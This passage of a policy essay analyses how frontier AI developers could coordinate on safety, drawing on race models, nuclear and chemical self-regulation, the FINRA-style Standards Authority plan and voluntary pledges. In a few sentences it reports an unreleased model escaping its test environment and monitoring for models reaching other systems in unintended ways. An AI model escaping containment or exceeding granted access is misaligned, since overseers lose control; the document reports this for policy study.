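There is an argument that developers are safer if they know less about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works safely with probability equal to its chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity, the degree to which a team minds a rival's safe victory. At full enmity, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

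Armstrong and his co-authors model two teams at full enmity that can see each other's capabilities. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it is willing to drop all precautions. The stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.8, it can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, the risk is 90 per cent. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose an intermediate level of safety. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

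The average risk of disaster for two teams, if the maximum capability is 1, is as follows.

| What each team knows | Full enmity | Half enmity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Real developers already know a great deal about their own models, so the relevant comparison is between knowing only one's own capability and also knowing the rival's. At full enmity, learning about the rival does not change the average risk, and at half enmity it reduces it. The objection to sharing information is therefore weaker than the general conclusion suggests, at least for two teams. It still applies when the race is close, because a leader that knew only its own strength might keep a fair amount of safety but would abandon most of it on learning that a rival was just behind.

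The race in the model happens only once, and the teams make no promises to each other, so nobody can benefit from detecting a broken agreement. Such detection is the main reason for sharing information about compliance. The model gives developers a reason to be careful with news about capabilities, especially news that a rival has nearly caught up, but no reason to hide whether they completed their tests.

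Developers can partly separate safety information from information that helps their competitors. The Forum's agreement is meant to do this by limiting how members may use what they learn. But a member that warns the others about a capability of concern also reveals how far its own model has come, and the others will still know this even if the rules limit how they use it. Anthropic described its redactions of METR's assessment as removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions left METR's main conclusions in place, which suggests that separation is possible, but they removed most of the best evidence.

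Checking an agreement without revealing capabilities is hardest for pacing, the deliberate slowing of progress so that safety work can keep up, because the agreement itself limits capabilities. An evaluator could confirm that a company has stayed below the agreed limit without publishing how far below it is. METR would be well placed to do this for Anthropic and OpenAI, since it has agreements with both, but it would have to become more willing to compare them. In its pilot earlier in 2026, METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

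## Industry bodies that set and enforce shared rules

An evaluator inside a company can discover that the company has cut its tests, but someone still has to decide whether this broke a rule and what the consequences should be. A self-regulatory body, an industry-run organisation that sets rules for its members and may penalise them, can make those decisions. Executives who meet regularly can try to settle such matters among themselves, but only while the same people attend and remain on speaking terms.

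A standing industry body has its own staff and budget, so it can outlast its founders and keep a record of how each member has behaved. It can organise a response by all members when only one has been harmed, so a developer that cheats one rival risks its dealings with all the others. It can also fine or expel a careless member, so the others don't have to retaliate by becoming careless themselves.

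### A judge without police

Medieval merchants often had to trust people they might never meet again. At the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, a seller could deliver worse goods than he had promised and leave before the buyer noticed. A judge could rule against him but could not seize his property once he had gone home. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents a model of how such a judge might still keep traders honest.

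Traders in the model meet a new partner every round and never meet the same one twice. Each deal is a prisoner's dilemma. Honest trade earns each side 1, a trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1, and two cheats get nothing. If traders know nothing about each other's past, they all cheat at every opportunity, however patient they are, because nobody they meet later has a reason to treat them differently. If everyone knew everyone's history, honesty could survive, since a cheat's next partner could punish him on the victim's behalf. Spreading that much information would be expensive, but a judge makes most of it unnecessary:

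1. Before a deal, each trader pays a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. If both have asked and both records are clean, they trade honestly. Otherwise they do not.
3. A trader who is cheated can complain, at a further cost, but only if he paid for a search beforehand.
4. The judge awards damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the debt and nobody trades honestly with him again.

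The system works if

(1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ) ≥ F ≥ α − 1

where F is what it costs the cheat to pay the damages. The left side is the value of all later honest trade after fees, and a cheat will not pay more than that to keep trading. The right side is the gain from cheating once. The damages must also be large enough to make a complaint worth the victim's trouble.

These conditions are less demanding than they may look. In one of the paper's examples, traders stay honest if δ is 0.9, even though cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a search takes a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim.

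The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 correspond to an α of 2. If searches are free and complaints cost little, the threshold for δ is 0.5, the same as for two developers who always face each other and retaliate permanently. It rises to 0.53 if a search takes a tenth of the gains from cooperation, and to 0.67 if it takes half. Records that are inexpensive to use can therefore make strangers almost as accountable to each other as permanent partners.

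The formula also implies a limit on private fines. A company will pay a fine voluntarily only if it would lose more by being excluded, so a fine deters cheating only where the threat of exclusion would have deterred it too. The fine gives the offender a way back, so that one breach does not end cooperation permanently, but it does not lower the threshold. To lower the threshold, a body has to control something else that its members value. If membership brings a further benefit worth 1 point a round to a developer with the usual payoffs, the developer loses 3 points a round when excluded instead of 2, and the threshold for δ falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With a benefit of 2 points, it falls to a third.

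In Milgrom and his co-authors' model of medieval trade, a judge hears complaints only from traders who have paid him to check their trading partner's record. Traders therefore pay for these checks to protect themselves, which also helps enforce the rules for everyone. An AI industry body might likewise reserve its certificate for companies that accept audits.

An AI industry body would find it harder to enforce shared rules than the merchants did, for two reasons. A buyer knew when a seller had cheated him, so the merchants needed only a judge, but an AI body would also need inspectors to detect violations. Exclusion was also a stronger penalty for a merchant, who lost his living if nobody would trade with him. A developer expelled by its competitors could keep selling to its customers, and expulsion would hurt it only if customers, insurers or governments responded.

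Historians also dispute the model's account of the Champagne fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private ones, enforced contracts there. The model's logic does not depend on what happened in Champagne, but the finding removes a famous example of merchants managing without public authority. Two modern industries offer better evidence of how much a private body can do and how much it needs government backing.

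### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set its own safety standards and check that plants met them, and before the end of the year the American electricity companies with nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They had good reason to hurry, because another accident at any plant might have closed all the others. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's later study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

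About every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant to grade it on a scale from 1 to 5. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who know what a well-run plant looks like and are hard to fool. The institute does not publish the grades, but it shows them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses that plant endangers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade costs the plant's owner money.

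The institute mostly works separately from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a plant. But the institute can turn to the commission when a company ignores it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of the chemical industry, mentions that the institute had twice chosen to give the commission its own assessment of a plant. In one case, the commission ordered a shutdown.

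American plants became much more reliable under this system. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. The institute's share of the credit is hard to determine because the commission also tightened its rules after the accident, companies earn more when their reactors run without interruption, and every operator joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The inspections can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had been growing for years, and neither the institute nor the commission had caught it.

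Nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI developers lack. In the 1980s, most of them sold electricity in their own territory at regulated prices, so a company that shut down a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to another member. The institute had to stop companies from neglecting their shared reputation, but it did not have to stop them from racing each other.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

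In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In the industry's own polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. As Nash notes, trade associations have generally imposed environmental codes on their members in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

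In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together specified more than 100 management practices but did not set the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

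Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

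King and Lenox tested whether companies in the programme would improve without formal penalties. Some scholars expected that they would, because members would embarrass each other into it, adopt new values or pick up better methods at meetings. Others expected companies to join for the good name and then do little. The data came from a federal register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how far each facility's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and line of business.

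The companies in the programme tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, which made sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year, and found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster.

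Membership was voluntary, so this comparison cannot fully separate the programme's effect from existing differences between members and non-members. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this problem by using factors that influence whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. Their data covered more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. By their estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants in their data was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so members lost roughly four years of progress. The estimate is reliable only if those factors had no other effect on pollution, but both studies found that the programme did not help.

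King and Lenox suggest how such a programme could make things worse. Without it, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. A common code makes careful and careless companies look alike. After an accident, a careless company can also cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. Once the pressure eases, the company can spend less on prevention.

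The industry has since changed the programme. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman answered the criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. The pollution data in both studies end before these changes, so they show what happened under self-assessment but not how well the later version works.

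### What separated the two industries

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Teams from the institute and other plants | Each company checks itself |
| What they check | How well the plant performs | Whether the company has adopted the practices |
| What a poor performer faces | A bad grade in front of other chief executives and dearer insurance | Offers of help and gentle pressure |
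| Regulator in reserve | Can close the plant in question | Enforces pollution law but not the codes |

The table omits the risk that one company's accident would harm the whole industry, because both industries faced it. The risk was probably greater in nuclear power, where every company used similar technology and answered to the same regulator, but the chemical companies also knew that Bhopal had damaged them all. This shared risk gave both industries a reason to set up a body, but it did not give each member a reason to follow the body's rules.

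When self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, not just the company responsible, as Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Suppose six developers would each lose 6 points under strict new laws. If one developer's breach raises the chance of such laws by ten percentage points, the six together lose an expected 3.6 points. The offender's share of that loss is only 0.6 points, and with the usual payoffs it gains 2 points by cheating. The threat of regulation therefore does not restrain the offender, but it gives the other five a strong interest in an industry body that can.

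The Nuclear Regulatory Commission poses a different kind of threat because it can act against a single plant, so the offender alone bears the penalty. A private body that can call on such a regulator can threaten an offender with more than embarrassment.

Two industries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The chemical companies were also more numerous and more varied than the nuclear operators, which would have made any scheme harder to run. Still, nothing in the record of Responsible Care suggests that meetings, shared values and a published code are enough without inspections or penalties.

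### The American brokers' regulator

Most of the recent proposals for AI are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Unlike the nuclear operators of the 1980s, FINRA's members compete directly for customers. According to the Cato Institute, FINRA and its predecessors relied on people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms, investigate violations and discipline or expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions.

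According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, a supervised body of this kind differs from voluntary self-regulation because a statute gives it authority, firms must belong to it, and the government oversees its work. In the merchant model's terms, the law makes membership extremely valuable, because a broker that loses it can no longer do most of its business. FINRA can therefore collect fines that no firm would pay to a voluntary association of its competitors.

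The idea of a similar body for AI spread quickly in 2026. Thomas (2026) proposed one in April, and Google published its own version in June. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, in which independent technical experts would review AI models. It would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

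Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei favoured something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block model releases from its first day.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a body that is weaker than either proposal. The provisionally named Standards Authority for Frontier AI would follow FINRA's example but have no government oversight. The companies first sought a federally backed body, but that effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

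*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

The Authority would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release;
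- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- deciding who is qualified to audit models and the companies that build them.

A common standard would prevent some of the disputes that vague promises cause. Rules on reporting would make it harder for a company to look safe by disclosing nothing. Certifying auditors could also make them less dependent on the goodwill of the companies they examine, particularly if the Authority chose and paid them. The published plans mention auditors' qualifications but not who would choose or pay them.

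The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. The group also has not decided who may join. The Authority would define which models count as frontier models and need evaluation. The group does not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

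The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, is also under discussion. The names discussed for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre. Some of the people under discussion had not heard from the group. Barnes would bring useful experience, but she would have to stay out of any decision about whether METR qualifies as an auditor.

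The largest gap is in enforcement, as Stan notes that the companies have not set out the Authority's enforcement powers. Without them, it would resemble Responsible Care with better auditors. Publishing its reports might still make a difference, because customers and investors could react to failures that the Authority could not punish. It could have more effect if insurers or large customers required its certificate, which would make membership more valuable, as the extra points do in the merchant model. The government is a weak backup regulator for now, because the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages some outside evaluation but provides no penalty that the Authority could invoke.

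The companies were aiming for a launch by early 2027, but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have announced a launch, members or penalties.

### The argument over self-regulation

Many critics doubt that AI companies will restrain themselves when restraint is expensive. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation was insufficient for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to giving so much influence over the rules to the head of a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader may sincerely want a slower race and also benefit from rules that make it hard for rivals to overtake.

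Smaller competitors fear exclusion. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they will protect. The concern is reasonable, because three companies that decide which models need testing, what the tests involve and who may run them could easily settle on requirements that suit their own products and budgets. Developers of open models may be worst off, since they have little say in the plan and might later have to comply with it.

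李 reports a more cynical objection from a participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work, who warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. Responsible Care, for example, began as a response to bad polls, and its members could benefit from the improved reputation without reducing their pollution any faster.

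Government supervision would not satisfy everyone either. Some conservatives have long criticised FINRA as an opaque private body with powers that belong to the state. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls that criticism but concludes that the model may suit AI because the technology moves faster than federal agencies can write rules.

Speed is also central to the case for the Authority. The nuclear operators founded their institute within nine months of Three Mile Island, and three companies that already agree on the need for standards can probably act sooner than a divided Congress. Hassabis expects the companies to provide most of the money because the people who understand frontier models, and the computers needed to test them, are mostly in the industry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, also see a coordination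 problem that a body modelled on FINRA could help solve, though the body they had in mind would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Founders of the Authority can also argue that common rules let a company be careful without falling behind. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This argument is strong for rules that bind everyone but weaker for a voluntary body that competitors can stay out of. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

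The critics disagree about whether the Authority would have too little power or too much, and both sides could be right. The Authority cannot deter cheating if companies lose nothing when it withdraws their certificates, but if they would lose most of their customers, the three founders can use that power against a competitor. Public supervision would help with both problems, since a regulator could back the penalties and hear appeals from companies that consider them unfair. Two months after the plan for the Authority became public, Amodei asked for legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, so at least one of the founding companies does not expect voluntary standards to be enough.

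## Public promises and the reputations they put at stake

Unless a legislature acts on Amodei's request, much of what frontier developers owe each other depends on their own promises. If a company breaks a private promise to a rival, only that rival has a reason to react, but if the promise was public, customers may leave, employees may resign, investors may doubt the company's other statements, and officials may conclude that the industry cannot govern itself. Breaking a public promise therefore puts the company's future dealings with all these groups at risk, and most of them will still be there after the race between developers is over.

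### What an audience adds

A public promise can deter cheating even in a known last round, when cooperation normally breaks down, because outsiders can still respond after the rival no longer can. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a developer gains 2 points by cheating in the final round with its rival. Suppose that outsiders who feel deceived then reduce its payoff by ℓ points in every later round, and that it values each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The total loss is worth ℓ × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19ℓ, so the developer keeps its word if ℓ is above about 0.11, which is a small loss of goodwill per round.

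The loss of reputation fades as people forget. If it shrinks by 30 per cent a round, it has to start at about 0.7 points. The loss also disappears if the winner becomes powerful enough not to need customers or official approval. Some outsiders gain from a breach, such as customers who get a better model sooner.

Employees may pay the most attention to their company's public promises. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month, publicly criticised the company's priorities and joined Anthropic. OpenAI lost a prominent researcher to a competitor even though outsiders could not check how much computing power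 the team had received.

### Cheap talk, costly steps and conditional commitments

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. A developer that plans to cut its tests can praise safety as warmly as one that plans to keep them, so the words alone should not change a rival's opinion of either developer. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

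Even promises that carry no penalty if broken can help developers who would both prefer to cooperate but doubt each other. When both developers give enough weight to future payoffs (a high δ), mutual caution and mutual defection are both equilibria, and each side can learn from an announcement which one the other expects.

A sacrifice is more informative if genuine cooperators are more likely to make it than other companies are. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is a genuine cooperator. At a δ of 0.6, cooperation is worth trying only if A puts that chance above 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of cooperators would delay a model in B's position, but only 20 per cent of other companies would, a delay raises A's estimate to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63 per cent. If both kinds of company would delay equally often, perhaps because their computers were not ready anyway, A learns nothing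 from the delay.

A conditional commitment is a promise to act if rivals verifiably do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Bloomberg in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined. Such a promise avoids the worst outcome in the model, being careful alone, because the promiser need not move until the others do. That also makes it weak evidence of the promiser's intentions, since a developer that is sure its rivals will refuse can offer to stop at no risk. Without agreed terms and a way to check them, such as evaluators inside each company, the condition cannot be met, and every developer can truthfully say that it is waiting for the others. The offer becomes informative once the condition could be met.

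Amodei has made a different kind of conditional promise, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The condition depends on the company's own opinion, so no rival can tell whether it has been met.

### Promises in experiments

People keep promises more often than simple self-interest would suggest. David Sally's 1995 survey of experiments on prisoner's dilemmas and similar games found that letting participants talk first raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points on average. Most of that talk was face to face, between people with little money at stake.

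Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested the effect of written messages in a game played once between strangers. The first player could let the second choose between acting fairly and keeping more money. Second players acted fairly 44 per cent of the time without messages and 67 per cent when they could write to the first player beforehand. Even when the second player acted fairly, the first had a one in six chance of getting nothing, so a disappointed player could not be sure of having been cheated, a problem AI developers would recognise.

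Christoph Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, had some players change partners after exchanging messages. Players who still faced the person they had made a promise to kept their word about three quarters of the time, while those whose new partner had received a promise from somebody else acted fairly only about half the time. The result suggests that people feel bound by their own word rather than by what the other person expects. A chief executive who inherits a predecessor's pledge may therefore feel freer to drop it.

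It may also matter whether a promise is volunteered or prompted. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven studied a television game show in which two contestants decided whether to share a prize. Contestants who volunteered a promise were more likely to share, but a promise prompted by the host did not predict whether they would share. Governments prompted several of the AI industry's best-known pledges.

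### A model of voluntary safety commitments

In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira asked whether developers should be free to choose which rules bind them. They started from the short race described earlier, in which unsafe development spreads unless the risk of disaster exceeds 78 per cent. Punishing all unsafe work would help when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, it would slow down developers who earn more by moving fast, even allowing for disasters.

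Han and his co-authors describe an alternative in which each developer decides whether to sign a binding agreement to work safely. Other signatories or an institution slow down anyone who signs and then works unsafely, but developers who do not sign face no penalty. They found that this arrangement leads to the better outcome at every level of risk in a short race, because developers sign where safety benefits them jointly and otherwise stay out.

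The result depends mostly on the penalties. If a developer moves at 1.5 times the safe speed, the others have to cut its speed by at least a third to remove its advantage, and they have to notice the breach while the race is still on. No existing pledge between AI companies gives anyone that power. Like the earlier model, this one leaves out harm to the public.

### From OpenAI's charter to the Seoul commitments

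OpenAI made the earliest and most ambitious pledge in its April 2018 charter, which expressed concern that the late stages of AI development could become a race without time for safety. The company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI before it did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

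Keeping this promise would end the race to be first, at least between two projects that trusted each other. But OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor shares its values, is careful enough and is close enough to success. It appears never to have invoked the clause, and outsiders cannot tell whether it should have. OpenAI now expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a rival with similar expectations might already be close to meeting the suggested trigger.

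On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

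The commitments had loopholes, mostly in what they covered. They applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They were to last until regulations on much the same subjects came into force, and nobody had the job of checking that companies kept the commitments.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more followed. The signatories included xAI, France's Mistral, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds.

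The pause was conditional on risk rather than on the conduct of rivals. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. It could also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

### How well companies complied

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 pledge against a detailed rubric based on its eight commitments. They gave credit only for conduct that a company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

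A company that scored zero on security may still have protected its model weights. It may have said nothing to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories do not build frontier models. The study therefore measures what outsiders could know. Reputation depends on that information, because a company gains little credit for a promise it keeps in secret and loses none if it secretly breaks it.

The first test of the Seoul pledge was whether companies published a framework. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so, according to METR. One of the 12, xAI, had released only a draft, which it promised to replace within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August.

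SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and the lowest score was 8. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored 52 per cent. Nearly all failed to search systematically for unknown risks, to define in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to say at what level of capability they would pause development, although the Seoul pledge depended on such thresholds.

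SaferAI's scores measure the quality of companies' written policies, not whether companies follow them. Disputes over whether companies kept their commitments have usually been about definitions. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word. Google had called the release experimental and maintained that it was keeping its commitments. That April, OpenAI issued no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies could point to the wording of their commitments in their defense, so their critics had a weaker case than if the companies had plainly broken them.

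### Companies rewrite their own policies

Companies' own safety policies are more specific than their joint pledges, and easier to change. Since its revision in April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's. Two months before the revision, Google DeepMind had written that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

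These clauses are written trigger strategies. The threat that carelessness will spread deters only a rival that wants others to be careful, and a reckless developer might welcome less careful competitors.

Anthropic's policy was more demanding at first and has changed more. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required it to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, the company removed some kinds of insider from the attackers that the standard had to stop.

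The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It promised instead to issue regular risk reports, publish safety goals and at least match its competitors' safety efforts. According to Time, it would delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly. In *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, Voss (2026) calls the change a downgrade under competitive pressure.

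One can read such a revision as a breach of trust. A promise to pause is meant for times when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as such a time approached. The promise was part of the reason employees had joined the company and policymakers had trusted voluntary measures. If a company can rewrite a rule whenever the rule is about to constrain it, rivals should treat the rule as a prediction of what the company will find convenient.

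The other reading is that Anthropic revised its promise in good faith. It wrote the first version before anyone knew how to measure many of the dangers, and it had expected other developers to adopt similar limits. A company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one. A credible but weaker promise can also be more valuable than a strong one that nobody believes. Because Anthropic published the change and its reasons, rivals could respond at once. In the model, a developer that gives such notice does not get the temptation payoff of 5 from an unsuspecting partner.

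Both readings have some merit. Anthropic made the change openly, which answers the charge of deceit but does not make up for the loss of a rule that let rivals predict when Anthropic would stop. A revision would be easier to defend if the company announced it well before the old rule was due to apply and replaced that rule with something outsiders could check. The risk reports are a partial replacement of this kind. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic announced the change early enough, because the company knew more than anyone else about how close its models were to the limit.

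Written thresholds do sometimes constrain developers. Voss reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and that some business customers lost access mid-task. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI might have paused after the escape even without a framework, but the framework gave its staff a standard to cite.

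### The employees' letter of July 2026

Some people who build AI models have tried to make a joint slowdown possible. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July with 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, warned that automated research could push AI beyond human understanding or control. It also said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

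The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and senior staff at Google. Anthropic endorsed the petition as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By mid-September, the petition had 1,386 signatories.

The signatories asked for the means to make a promise to slow down credible, but they did not make that promise themselves, even on the condition that others slowed down too. They gave up little by signing, and the personal comments beside their names carried no company's authority. The letter's value lies in what it showed researchers about each other's views. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Before July, a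 researcher at OpenAI might have guessed that counterparts at Google shared the same worry. Afterwards, each could see the other's name and knew that the other could see theirs.

The letter also makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody warned them. Sutskever cautioned in his comment that the effort would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

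### The White House Accord

Two months later, the US president asked for promises from the companies themselves. On 29 September 2026, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the Accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

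- internal monitoring of a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it accesses other systems in unintended ways;
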